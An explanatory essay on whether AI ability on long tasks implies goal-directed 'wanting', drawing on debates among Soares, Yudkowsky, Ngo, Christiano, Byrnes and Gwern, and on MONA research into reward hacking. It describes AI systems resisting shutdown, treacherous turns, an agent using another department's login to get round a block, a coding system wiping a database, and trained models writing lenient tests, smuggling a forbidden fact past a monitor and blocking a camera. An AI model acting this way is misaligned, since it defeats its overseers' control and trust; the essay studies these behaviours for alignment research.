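But somebody has to write that line, and until then the planner has no drive. An owner who connects a harmless planner to the real world creates a real danger, so that concern is about whether the separation would last in use. The concern about training bears more directly on the argument from hard problems, and it is a prediction about what developers would get by default. Yudkowsky stressed that very little is strictly necessary across all possible designs for a mind, and that he was talking about the first systems people are likely to build. By 2021, he was not claiming that a capable planner without a drive is impossible.

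### Understanding the world without acting in it

Ngo rejected the idea that an AI must pursue goals to solve harder problems. He thought people might build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans do but are significantly less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having less large-scale motivation and less ability to act on it over long periods. He thought a system trained mainly to make predictions would, by default, lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue their goals.

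Ngo's clearest example was a theorem-prover. One program proposes theorems and another tries to prove them, and each improves by competing with the other. Ngo expected that such an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without goals about the outside world. He also saw GPT-3 as some evidence for his position, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

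Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is very much about goals, because people prove small theorems on the way to larger ones. But he allowed that a theorem-prover could get its direction from an outer search program, as AlphaZero does, and that this program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. (AlphaZero is DeepMind's game-playing system, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.) He thought it plausibly much easier to build a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems, and said that his model of intelligence did not rule this out. GPT-3 impressed him less, because he thought it relied on a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns.

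After this concession, they disagreed mostly about how far the theorem-prover's safety extends to other work. Yudkowsky ranked three kinds of problem by danger. He considered pure mathematics the least dangerous, because the AI doesn't need to model the real world. He ranked science second if it uses only observations the AI had no part in producing, such as the records of a particle collider that other people built and ran. He considered active science the most dangerous of the three, because an AI that designs experiments has to plan how to act on the world to get the information it needs.

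Ngo expected an AI's abilities to grow gradually, while Yudkowsky expected them to come in steps. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of causal reasoning matters less than having the faculties for it. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million. He also recalled that a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small pieces of text) could then handle about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold increase didn't surprise him.

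Ngo's forgetful scientist fits Soares's argument, because it doesn't pursue anything for long and it fails at projects that last a month. Ngo could therefore accept that a single system working alone on a long project needs to keep returning to its target, and still hold that much valuable intellectual work doesn't take that form. One reader of Soares's post similarly found the argument plausible for planning tasks but less so for design tasks.

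### Which obstacles count?

Soares's definition refers to "many obstacles", but he doesn't specify which, and his chess example shows why this matters. He observes that a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, so it has a certain kind of want. A reader objected that the program would do nothing if someone tipped the board over or refused to move its pieces. The reader concluded that if chess programs do want to win, we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour in the real world from its wanting something, and if they don't, a system can plan far ahead without wanting.

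The reader's dilemma is slightly oversimplified. We can use a chess program's want to predict how it will respond to obstacles on the board, but not to obstacles it can't represent, such as an upturned table. How dangerous a want is depends largely on the range of obstacles the system can recognise and overcome, and a program can be almost unbeatable within a very narrow range.

*The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces how this range grew in nature. It begins with a household thermostat, which turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It keeps the house within those limits in all sorts of weather, which makes its behaviour slightly "wantlike". But it doesn't predict, search or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely.

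The digger wasp is more flexible, though not always by much. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for anything unusual. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside, and she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A beaver is probably more flexible still. It may look for different twigs if the first ones turn out to be rotten, because its brain can hold a broad aim such as stopping the leak.

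According to *The Road to Wanting*, each small gain in prediction and planning helped animals to survive, so evolution kept making them more wantlike. This is good evidence for a link between ability and wanting, at least among animals, but weaker evidence that a capable system would resist people who tried to stop it. The obstacles animals faced were nearly all predators, rivals or bad luck, and animals that gave in to these left fewer descendants. Evolution therefore didn't favour creatures that worked hard until somebody asked them to stop. A developer might well have reason to build a system that behaves this way, although whether training can produce one is a separate question.

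### Who holds the target?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to what Soares inferred from the definition. An AI that is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" may not want X at all. Christiano suggested that the same AI, if asked about Y, may be just as good at maximising Y. In that case it is using a general skill at working out the consequences of actions, and the person asking supplies the aim.

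A company could try this with its pump designer by asking first for the most efficient pump possible and then for the cheapest. A designer that wanted efficiency for its own sake would tend to use expensive bearings in the second pump. If the second pump is as cheap as it could be, the designer pursued efficiency in the first only because the company asked for it.

Another participant defended Soares by quoting an earlier comment of his that addresses a possible objection, that one question is not a long task. In it, he argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan fully in advance. A complete plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result and any new theory that result called for. Even a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of a game. Soares concluded that an AI that only answers questions would have to do one of four things: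 find no plan, run out of memory or time, return a plan that tells people to run some other reasoning system, or ask for each new observation as it arrives and recommend the next small action. In the last case, he thought, calling the AI an "oracle" only reassures people, who still have to make sure it is safe.

Another comment asked why people couldn't simply ask Christiano's question again at every step. Each morning, the company would tell the AI what had happened and ask what to do next about the pump. The AI might remember nothing from the day before, but together they would keep returning to the same target, and so would want the pump in the behaviourist sense. Soares had already made this point in his notes on the 2021 discussion, where he counted a loop of people and AI that keeps revising its plan as a plan that stays on target. But the company was pursuing the pump before it had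 an AI. If the company loses interest, the AI won't bring up the pump the next morning, provided the AI has no target of its own and hasn't been using its recommendations to serve one. Soares's claim about mismatched targets would bear on whether that condition holds, but his four steps don't establish the claim.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, defended Soares on different grounds. He argued that an AI that pursues whatever its prompt asks for still wants something, even though the prompt determines what it wants. He thought wanting came in degrees, and that a language model with the right prompt and scaffolding already had some wants. He agreed that an AI whose wants people could see and control would be very safe, but pointed out that Soares's title says only that ability correlates with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or out of control.

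Kokotajlo is right about what the definition covers, which makes Soares's conclusion easier to defend but also less worrying. Christiano observed that arguments about the danger of AI depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He called it a sleight of hand to show that an AI wants things in the mild sense of following its prompt and then conclude that it will undermine safety tests, because this changes the meaning of "want".

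Christiano also doubted that long tasks deserve special attention. He found it more plausible that a system that earns high reward in many different situations would come to want reward itself, or something correlated with it. He asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't be able to do until it wanted things. A reader offered an example from Soares's earlier writing, in which researchers would train a model only on material from before 1991, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it thought of the indirect answers that people have proposed since. This would be a good test of originality, but a model could pass it in one sitting without overcoming any practical obstacles.

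Another commenter tried to turn the disagreement into a forecast. The commenter expected AI to be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without being generally goal-directed across situations. The forecast itself covered only novels. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter was 85 per cent confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it.

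The commenter admitted they did not know how to measure "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and another reader replied that this was almost the whole disagreement. A successful novel would therefore have settled only the first part of the forecast. Novels are also a weak test of Soares's argument, because an author can plan the ending and then plant the clues, without having to deal with people who refuse to cooperate.

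### When an order to stop becomes an obstacle

In a review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, accepted the link between ability and wanting but thought it was nothing new. He wrote that language models don't try hard to achieve long-range goals on their own, which relieves people who worry about AI and disappoints investors who would like an AI to found and run companies. Those investors are paying people to change this. Byrnes still voted against including the post in a collection of the best writing of 2023, partly because it ignored well-known reasons for hope.

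Byrnes listed three possibilities. An AI might want to achieve a long-range goal but also want to act with integrity and be helpful, and the second desire might win whenever the two conflicted. Its desires might be structured so that a *treacherous turn* (behaving well until it is strong enough to turn on people) never looked attractive in an unfamiliar situation. Byrnes was sceptical about achieving this in practice but thought the idea sound in principle. Or people might resist the economic pressure to build AI that accomplishes long-range goals by itself, and keep humans involved at each stage.

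The hope that integrity might win applies most directly to shutdown, and Soares's 2021 notes explain why he thinks shutdown would be difficult to arrange. He compared a strong plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The plan has to refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors in the way. Shutting an AI down is like fog, and giving it a new goal is like a mirror. Developers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except these, which Soares considers a very unnatural request. Yudkowsky endorsed the comparison. He recalled a workshop where people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down but wouldn't manipulate them into doing so. Other participants found a flaw in every proposal.

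This difficulty arises for a system that aims only at an outcome. If an AI's only goal is that the pump exists, a cancelled order is as bad as a bankrupt supplier, because either one means no pump. But a task can include the conditions under which it ends. A contractor hired to deliver a pump unless the client cancels can be relentless with suppliers and still stop work after a cancellation without having failed. Soares argues in four steps that success requires getting past whatever stands between a system and its target. That doesn't make cancellation an obstacle, because continuing to work on an unwanted pump would not accomplish the task the company set.

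One reader of his post drew a related distinction between being able to pursue goals and having one. The reader could decide to pursue almost any goal for almost any length of time, but this didn't mean that a single objective ruled the reader's whole life. Another reader compared some desires to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone fighting to keep it open. A reply pointed out that the owner probably has a lasting desire for money and sells pies only to get it. Similarly, an AI that stops working on the pump as soon as the company cancels may have had no further aim, or it may have a standing goal that the pump no longer serves.

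The argument from hard problems therefore supports a link between long tasks and task-bound persistence, at least where one system has to carry out the whole task. It doesn't establish a link between long tasks and standing goals. For that, Soares needs his other claim, that training will leave an AI with a target of its own, and whether it does depends on the training method. Task-bound persistence and a standing goal could also become harder to tell apart as tasks grow longer. An AI whose job is to keep a factory supplied with pumps indefinitely would spend years overcoming obstacles and building up reserves, much as an AI with a standing goal might, and its owners might see no difference until they told it to stop.

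## Whether designing is different from carrying out a plan

A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* accepted Soares's argument for planning tasks but doubted it for design tasks, such as designing a rocket or a nanofactory (a hypothetical factory that would assemble products from individual molecules). An AI might produce such a design in one pass, much as a language model often answers a question, and it would then have no course of action to return to if something unexpected happened.

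### Designing to a specification

The commenter imagined superhuman AI engineers that receive a specification and return a design. Human engineers would review the design, perhaps build prototypes, realise what they had left out of the specification, and ask again with a better one. People already do this with chatbots when they realise from an answer that their question was too vague.

Suppose the company builds the first pump its AI designs. The pump lifts 40 litres a minute to three metres on 55 watts, but it hums so loudly that nobody can work beside the cabinet. The company adds a noise limit to the specification and submits it again. The AI doesn't need to remember the first pump or prefer quiet, because the engineers are the ones who noticed the noise and persisted in trying to get rid of it.

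The commenter saw a risk that this process would favour designs that trick people into thinking they got what they wanted, because nobody sends those back. But they thought the pressure towards such designs would be weak, since the AI is only working to a specification. That seems right for a single project, in which the company might go through five designs. Training can involve millions of designs, though, and the pressure would be much greater if the AI were rewarded for engineers' approval during training.

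The arrangement also depends on prototypes that reveal an omission without doing much harm. The company loses a few hundred pounds on a noisy pump, but the first prototype of a nanofactory might do damage that revising the specification could not undo. In a separate discussion of AI that designs molecular machines, one participant thought the central danger was that people might fail to pose the problem in a way that captures what they want. Byrnes agreed that this was a danger, but thought it at least as serious that the AI might be trying to do something else.

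### Trial and error on paper

The commenter expected Yudkowsky to reject the idea of designing in one sweep. On the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky thinks superhuman engineering without reflection and exploratory design is implausible, or at least not the first kind people will find. *Exploratory design* means trying an idea, in the mind or in reality, seeing how it fails, and trying again. A designer who does this gets past obstacles on the way to a target, which is how Soares describes wanting.

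The pump example shows why the comparison is fair. A designer sketches a small, fast impeller and calculates that the pump will draw 70 watts, which is over the 60-watt limit. With a wider, slower impeller, the pump would draw 55 watts but no longer fit the cabinet, so the designer changes the housing. These obstacles all arise in the calculations, not from a refused sale or a cancelled order, yet the designer keeps trying to meet the same power limit and fit the same cabinet.

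In a later conversation from 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether discovery has to work this way. Ngo described two pictures. In one, scientists are very goal-directed about choosing and testing hypotheses. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with what the insights will lead to. Yudkowsky replied that the first picture is true and the second false. He argued that the flashes look unconnected to goals only because we can't see what produces them, just as the two hands of a watch seem unrelated to someone who has never seen the gears. He said that insights come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, and that even someone who searches by pure intuition has an intuition trained by past success and failure.

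Ngo thought the goal-directed picture probably described human scientists better, but he suspected this might be because evolution had done so little to prepare people for science. Evolution had done much more to prepare them for physical activity, and there he compared the deliberate part of the mind to a coach. The coach can tell a player what to practise, but the player does almost all the work, practising until the right movements come intuitively.

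Yudkowsky's point about trained intuition also supports the opposing view. If past failures can produce a good intuition, a system could do most of its trial and error during training and very little afterwards. Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a cat similarly in their first discussion. When a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain may change, and the next time it uses the changed parts without searching through alternatives. Its movements all tend towards catching the mouse because earlier failures shaped them. A network trained on a million simulated pumps might likewise produce a good impeller design without searching. Its developers would have used a goal to train it, but it would not need to keep checking the design against a target as it drew.

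This works only for problems similar to the ones in training, and Yudkowsky doubted that the most valuable design problems would be similar enough. When Ngo asked what kind of thinking inventing nanotechnology would take, Yudkowsky listed abandoning the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent the questions, working out which questions to ask, and making plans to answer them. An AI would have to do all this in fields where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. Ngo suggested that another narrow system might be trained to make up for the missing simulations. Yudkowsky answered that people with too few examples to train their AI would also have too few to train another AI to generate more.

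Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much theory a designer needs. Ngo thought that engineers had not really needed deep principles to build early engines. Yudkowsky said that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. The history fits Ngo's view better, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. But Newcomen developed his engine through years of trial and error, so it is a poor example of design without revision.

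A single pass therefore looks plausible for pumps, which engineers understand well and can simulate cheaply. It looks much less plausible for a nanofactory.

### What reasoning models do

The commenter replied to the view they attributed to Yudkowsky. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). The commenter thought superhuman engineering seemed less likely to need System 2 as language models became more sophisticated. A big enough network with enough training data might be able to do by intuition what people need deliberation to do.

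A language model runs a separate *forward pass* through its network for each small piece of text it writes, and each pass takes in the text from the passes before it. A page-long parts list takes hundreds of passes. Even a quick chatbot answer is not strictly "one pass", though the model may never go back and change anything.

The *reasoning models* that became standard in 2025 and 2026 do go back and revise earlier steps. Before answering, such a model generates a long stretch of working, in which it may try a method, find a mistake and switch to another method. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning. A model with access to a computer can also run its program, read the error message and revise the code.

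Developers thus made models much better at hard problems partly by adding the reflection that the commenter expected large networks to make unnecessary. This favours the view that iterative design is the more natural way to reach high ability, but it doesn't show that iteration is always necessary. Developers also train models on the written reasoning of other models, and a newer model can often immediately answer a question that an older one had to work through. But engineers then give the models harder problems, which may need deliberation again.

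Ngo and Yudkowsky also touched on something like these models in 2021. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers, and mostly doubted that a larger network of the same kind would do so a few years later. He then considered whether people might find some other way to get such papers out of "shallow" systems. He could not absolutely rule out a skilful scientist that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought it more likely that the shallow parts would add up to something deep. A reasoning model, which builds a long argument from many brief steps, fits either description, and we can't tell from its success which one is right without a test for depth.

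Whether an AI's ability to design can be separated from a drive to act in the world depends more on what the design steps affect. Crossing out an impeller and drawing another is a form of persistence, but it changes only the drawing.

### Reading about boron and seizing computers

Byrnes drew the distinction between these kinds of steps most clearly in the discussion of molecular machines. He supposed that someone wants an AI to produce a plan for a "nanobot", and that the plan is very hard to create and requires new insights. He thought the only way to get such a plan is to build something like an agent that is trying to create it. The agent would choose what to do next, such as rereading a particular journal article or thinking through a possibility, and would set itself smaller aims, such as understanding the chemistry of boron better. It would probably also need to monitor its own thinking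 to get better at choosing these aims.

All of these are *internal* steps, which affect only the AI's own work on the plan. An *external* step acts on the world outside that work. Byrnes's example of an internal step is reading an article to understand boron chemistry better, and his example of an external step is seizing more computing power for the same purpose. He wrote that if an AI took only internal steps, people would not have to worry that it might break out of its confinement while they thought it was working on the nanobot. But as far as he knew, nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent that would definitely always keep to internal steps.

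The problem is hard because both of his steps serve the same aim. A system that ranks its options only by how much they would improve its knowledge of boron has no reason to prefer the article to the computers. Either a limit on what the system can do or a tendency in the system itself to avoid such steps has to rule out the computers.

Many steps fall between designing and carrying out a plan. The AI might open an article stored on its machine, download one from a publisher, write to the author for unpublished data, or rent a hundred more processors with the company's credit card. A developer who allows only stored articles has a clear rule but may get a worse design. Allowing downloads lets the AI send requests to other people's computers, so the developer has to rely more on it to behave well.

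Even an AI that takes only internal steps eventually returns a plan, and people may act on it. When Ngo suggested a system that writes its plans down for people instead of carrying them out, Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

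He is right if the person understands nothing of what they are typing. But an engineer who gets a drawing of a pump can recalculate the flow and query an unexplained part, so her approval is more than a delay. Byrnes considered whether people could check a nanobot plan this way, understanding it thoroughly once they saw it even if they could never have invented it. He found it hard to see how they could be confident of telling a real plan from a booby trap. If they couldn't, they would need to know that the AI was really trying to make a nanobot plan, which he thought would mean solving the whole problem of making AI do what people intend.

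Ngo wondered whether it would help to train a system that outputs only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints a request for Ngo to save the world. The program is safe, but only because it does none of the searching that Yudkowsky thought was the source of the danger. A short description of a pump can still be useful, since engineers can fill in the rest. A short description of a nanofactory would be less useful if nobody could work out the missing details.

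### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern goes further than Byrnes, arguing that agents learn more than tools because they can choose their own data and experiments. He adds that agents can also decide how much computation to use on each problem.

One reason is that a system learns much more from some data than from other data. If a network that tells cats from dogs has been trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn little from another dog. It would learn more if it could select pictures of cats, and more still if it could select the pictures it classified with the least confidence. A robot arm is a more extreme case. A grip takes a long sequence of precise movements, so a record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, and a system that only studied the record would have nothing to learn from. It has to try its best guess, see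 what happens and try a better one.

Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. He adds that human records leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A tool trained on such records may be safe in the sense that it is not an agent, but dangerous because it performs badly as soon as it is used outside routine cases.

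These are good reasons to think that choice and feedback improve learning. But most of the actions Gwern lists are internal, in Byrnes's terms. Gwern counts it as an action when a network gives more weight to one part of its input, spends longer on a hard example, or picks the next example from an existing collection. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer and affected nobody. Only the last group on Gwern's list, which includes experiments and robots, involves an environment that isn't purely virtual. His evidence therefore supports iterative design much more than a drive to act in the world.

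Gwern would reply that an algorithm and its environment form continuous layers with no hard boundary between them, and that the more of these layers a system can model and control, the more it can do. He points out that even Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because so many drivers follow its directions. But some layers may add much less than others, even if they are continuous. An AI that designs pumps might gain a great deal from running its own simulations and almost nothing from controlling the company's bank account.

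### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing but communicate. It can therefore match the tool when other actions don't help, and do better when they do.

He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Neither assumption is easy to meet in practice. The coding system that wiped a production database could do something a tool could not, and it did worse as a result. A pump designer with a week to work and money for three prototypes might use all three on experiments whose lessons would have helped only with the following year's pumps. The second assumption also matters for safety, because an agent that explores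 enough has to accept worse results now for the sake of better ones later, and some developers may not want to train a system to do that.

The proof also assumes that giving an AI the ability to act takes no extra resources. Gwern concedes elsewhere in the essay that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and use up data learning to use their extra freedom. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore get better designs by building a tool than by building an agent. He expects agents to outperform tools in the long run, as computers and datasets grow and tasks become harder.

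Even if we grant all of this, "at least as good" allows for a tie, and Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent. The proof is also only about performance. An agent that limits itself to communicating is like a tool while it does so, but the proof doesn't show that it will keep limiting itself.

Most importantly for design, the proof compares an agent with a tool that works alone, but a company that uses a tool also has engineers who can run tests and tell the tool the results.

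### Finding the pressure at which a seal fails

Suppose the pump's seal holds at low pressure and fails at high pressure, and the company wants to know where it starts to fail. The test rig has 1,024 pressure settings. Everyone knows that the seal fails at the highest setting, and that if it fails at one setting, it fails at every higher one. Each test uses a new, identical seal. The lowest setting at which the seal fails could be any of the 1,024.

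If the company chooses each test after seeing the last result, it needs only ten tests. It starts at setting 512. If the seal fails there, the answer is between 1 and 512, and if it holds, the answer is between 513 and 1,024. Either way, 512 possibilities remain. Each later test uses the middle of the remaining range and halves the possibilities, so the tenth test leaves one.

If the company has to choose all its tests in advance, it needs 1,023. If it left out setting 700, for example, it could not tell a seal that starts to fail at 700 from one that starts to fail at 701, because both would give the same result in every other test. The same is true of every setting except the highest, where the company already knows the result.

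Gwern gives the general form of this result, from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of *active learning*, in which a system chooses what data to ask for next. The number of tests needed to find a point to within a fraction ε of the whole range grows in proportion to 1/ε if the tests are fixed in advance, but only with log(1/ε) if they are chosen one at a time. The gap widens as the work gets more precise. With 1,048,576 settings, the company would need 20 tests if it chose them one at a time and 1,048,575 if it fixed them all in advance.

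The advantage in these numbers comes entirely from feedback, so the AI doesn't have to be an agent to get it. The count is the same whoever turns the valve. The AI can write "test setting 512", an engineer can run the test and type "it held", and the AI can write "test setting 768". It doesn't need a test rig, a budget or any wish to know about seals. It could even write "always test the middle of the remaining range" on the first day, and the engineer could do the rest without it.

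She would not have to report back often, either. Suppose she consults the AI only once during the work. She first tests every 32nd setting, from 32 to 992, which takes 31 tests and narrows the answer to a group of 32 settings. She shows the AI the results, and it lists the 31 tests that will find the answer within that group. The total is 62 tests instead of 1,023, so consulting the AI once achieves about 95 per cent of the possible saving.

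In a real project, seals vary, so the engineer might have to repeat some tests. She might also get a result that fits neither of the expected outcomes. For example, a seal could hold at high pressure but leak at low pressure because the shaft vibrates at the speed used in that test. The rule about testing the middle would then be useless, and somebody would have to think of a new one. Soares objects to complete plans because nobody can write a branch for every surprise. But the engineer can take the unexpected result back to the AI, as she did with the others, if there is time before the seal has to be fixed.

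### When nobody has time to decide

How much a person slows the work depends on how long the other steps take. If each seal test runs for a day and the engineer needs ten minutes to read the result and set up the next test, she accounts for less than one per cent of the total time, and replacing her with an AI would hardly speed up the work. If each test is instead a one-second simulation, ten tests take ten seconds without her and about an hour and forty minutes with her. A company would surely let the AI run those tests by itself, but because simulations are internal steps, it could do this without letting the AI act outside the computer.

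Some work requires fast action in the physical world. If a valve downstream of the pump closes suddenly, a pressure wave travels back through the water at more than a kilometre a second and can reach the seal within a few thousandths of a second. An engineer couldn't read a gauge in that time, let alone ask an AI what to do, so something has to open a relief valve without waiting for her.

The same is true of high-frequency trading. Gwern calculates that if a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Trading firms can't accept that limit, so they remove people from the decisions, and when something goes wrong it can be hard for anyone to step in before the losses mount. In 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital about 440 million dollars in some 45 minutes.

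People can still make some of these decisions in advance. An engineer can choose the pressure at which a spring-loaded relief valve opens, and the valve then needs no intelligence. A trading firm can set the loss at which its program must stop. These rules work for events that somebody foresaw. When something unforeseen happens during fast work, nobody has time to consult an AI and then act on its advice, so a system must choose and act by itself to respond well.

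## Whether training can give the ability without the drive

For most design work, an AI could propose the tests and leave engineers to run them. But developers would have to train such an AI, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, whether or not anyone intended it. Soares expects training to leave a capable AI with a goal of its own. How likely that is depends partly on what the developers reward.

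### What training gives credit for

In pretraining, a language model gets credit for predicting the next small piece of text. The developers fixed the text beforehand, so a model learning from a pump manual can't earn credit by steering the manual towards words that are easier to predict. It can still learn to write a plan that runs for pages, because people wrote plans like that. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar point about any training that looks only one step ahead. Such training limits the planning that comes from the training itself, but the finished system may still behave in ways that work over many steps.

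Developers can also train a model to imitate people at work. If the records show engineers reporting a broken test rig, or borrowing another team's rig without asking, the model learns to do the same. It becomes roughly as persistent as the people it copies. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes considers an AI whose training is more than 99.999 per cent imitation of human writing, with a trace of reinforcement learning. He would mostly accept that such an AI would plan towards an aim only when both the aim and the method were typical of people, and a coup against humanity is not. But he is highly sceptical that this kind of training could produce AI powerful enough to transform the world.

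Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teachers, because they only have to recognise good work, which is often easier than producing it. They can judge each step or only the result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organisation Ought, calls systems supervised in these two ways *process-based* and *outcome-based*. Ought prefers to supervise the process, partly because some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, produce outcomes too late to learn from, and partly because it expects powerful systems to game whatever measure of outcomes people choose.

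### Rewards that come later

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards from a series of steps. The total is the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and the formula multiplies each reward by γ raised to the number of steps until it arrives. Suppose an agent will earn a reward of 1 for a finished pump ten steps from now. With γ at 0.99, that reward adds about 0.90 to the return from the current step. With γ at 0.9 it adds about 0.35, and with γ at 0.5 about 0.001.

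When γ is zero, every term after the first is zero, so G equals r₀. Training then never strengthens an action because of what it makes possible later. *Myopic training* works this way. The model may still be able to predict what will happen in ten steps, but training doesn't reward it for causing that outcome.

### A simulation that won't start

Suppose the company is training an agent to design pumps, and halfway through a job the simulation program won't start because its licence has expired. The agent can report this and stop, or it can work around the problem, for instance by using another department's login. A finished design that passes the final check gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0. To keep the sums simple, γ is 1.

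Reporting produces no design, so it earns 0. If the workaround leads to a passing design 60 per cent of the time, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. If the agent tried the workaround in a thousand blocked jobs, it would be rewarded about 600 times, but it would never be rewarded for a report. Occasionally trying a borrowed login is therefore enough for the agent to learn the habit in training, even if nobody wants it to.

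Now suppose an overseer scores each step when the agent proposes it, and γ is zero. She gives 0.8 for reporting promptly and 0.1 for borrowing the login, so training makes reporting more likely. Getting better at workarounds no longer raises the agent's score either, because a workaround that worked 99 per cent of the time would still get 0.1.

The overseer is essential here. If only finished designs earned reward and γ were zero, both actions would earn nothing at the moment the agent chose between them, and it would learn nothing about which to take. Her score replaces the foresight that the zero removed. But her scores offer much less protection if training also counts the later reward for a finished design:

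| What earns reward | Report | Workaround | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished design only | 0 | 0.6 | Workaround |
| Overseer's score only | 0.8 | 0.1 | Report |
| Both, when the workaround succeeds 60% of the time | 0.8 | 0.7 | Report |
| Both, when the workaround succeeds 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.0 | Workaround |

Training begins to favour the workaround over an honest report when the workaround succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A company that added step scores to outcome-based training might therefore get honest reports for months, then stop getting them as its agent became more skilful.

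Honest reporting reduces performance somewhat. In a hundred blocked jobs, the agent that borrows logins finishes about 60 designs by itself, while the one that reports finishes none until somebody renews the licence. If an engineer can do that in ten minutes, the company loses very little, but if the licence expires on a Friday night, it may lose a weekend of work. It would lose more if the workaround were a good idea. For example, the agent might replace the simulation with a simpler calculation that is adequate for this pump, and an overseer who didn't realise the calculation was adequate might score it 0.1 as well.

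The company could instead keep outcome-based training and give a reward of 0.7 for reporting a block, which is more than the 0.6 for the workaround. But this would also reward the agent for claiming that it was blocked whenever it thought a pump had less than a 70 per cent chance of passing. Somebody would have to check the claims. Confirming that a licence has expired is easy, but confirming that no motor on the market meets a specification could take days.

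### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

The overseer with γ at zero is a small version of *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues designed to prevent *reward hacking*. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that need two or more steps, none of which is enough by itself. An agent might first write a lenient acceptance test for its pump and then design a poor pump that passes.

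MONA trains the agent to choose the step with the highest sum of any immediate reward from the task and the overseer's *approval*, which is her estimate of how much the step will help later. She may ask the agent for an explanation or spend weeks on research before deciding. But she must not wait for the results and score those, because the agent would again gain from influencing them in ways she doesn't understand.

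Farquhar and colleagues also analysed the incentives formally. At each step, an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the task, while an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

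The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, two of which used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a programming task, the model first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct test cases, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced easy test cases and poor code that passed them. MONA earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests that the model had never seen. Both methods gave the model the same scores for each step and differed only in whether training passed credit for the second step back to the first.

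The programming test was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve its performance.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. One fact about the applicant predicted the right answer perfectly, but the model was not supposed to use it. With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions because it learned to pass the forbidden fact through its summary in a disguised form that a monitor missed. With MONA, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, the best possible using only the permitted information.

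The remaining environment was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game if it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. In the researchers' released data for a small neural network, an agent at the end of ordinary training used this hack in 91.5 per cent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. An agent trained with MONA used the hack in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

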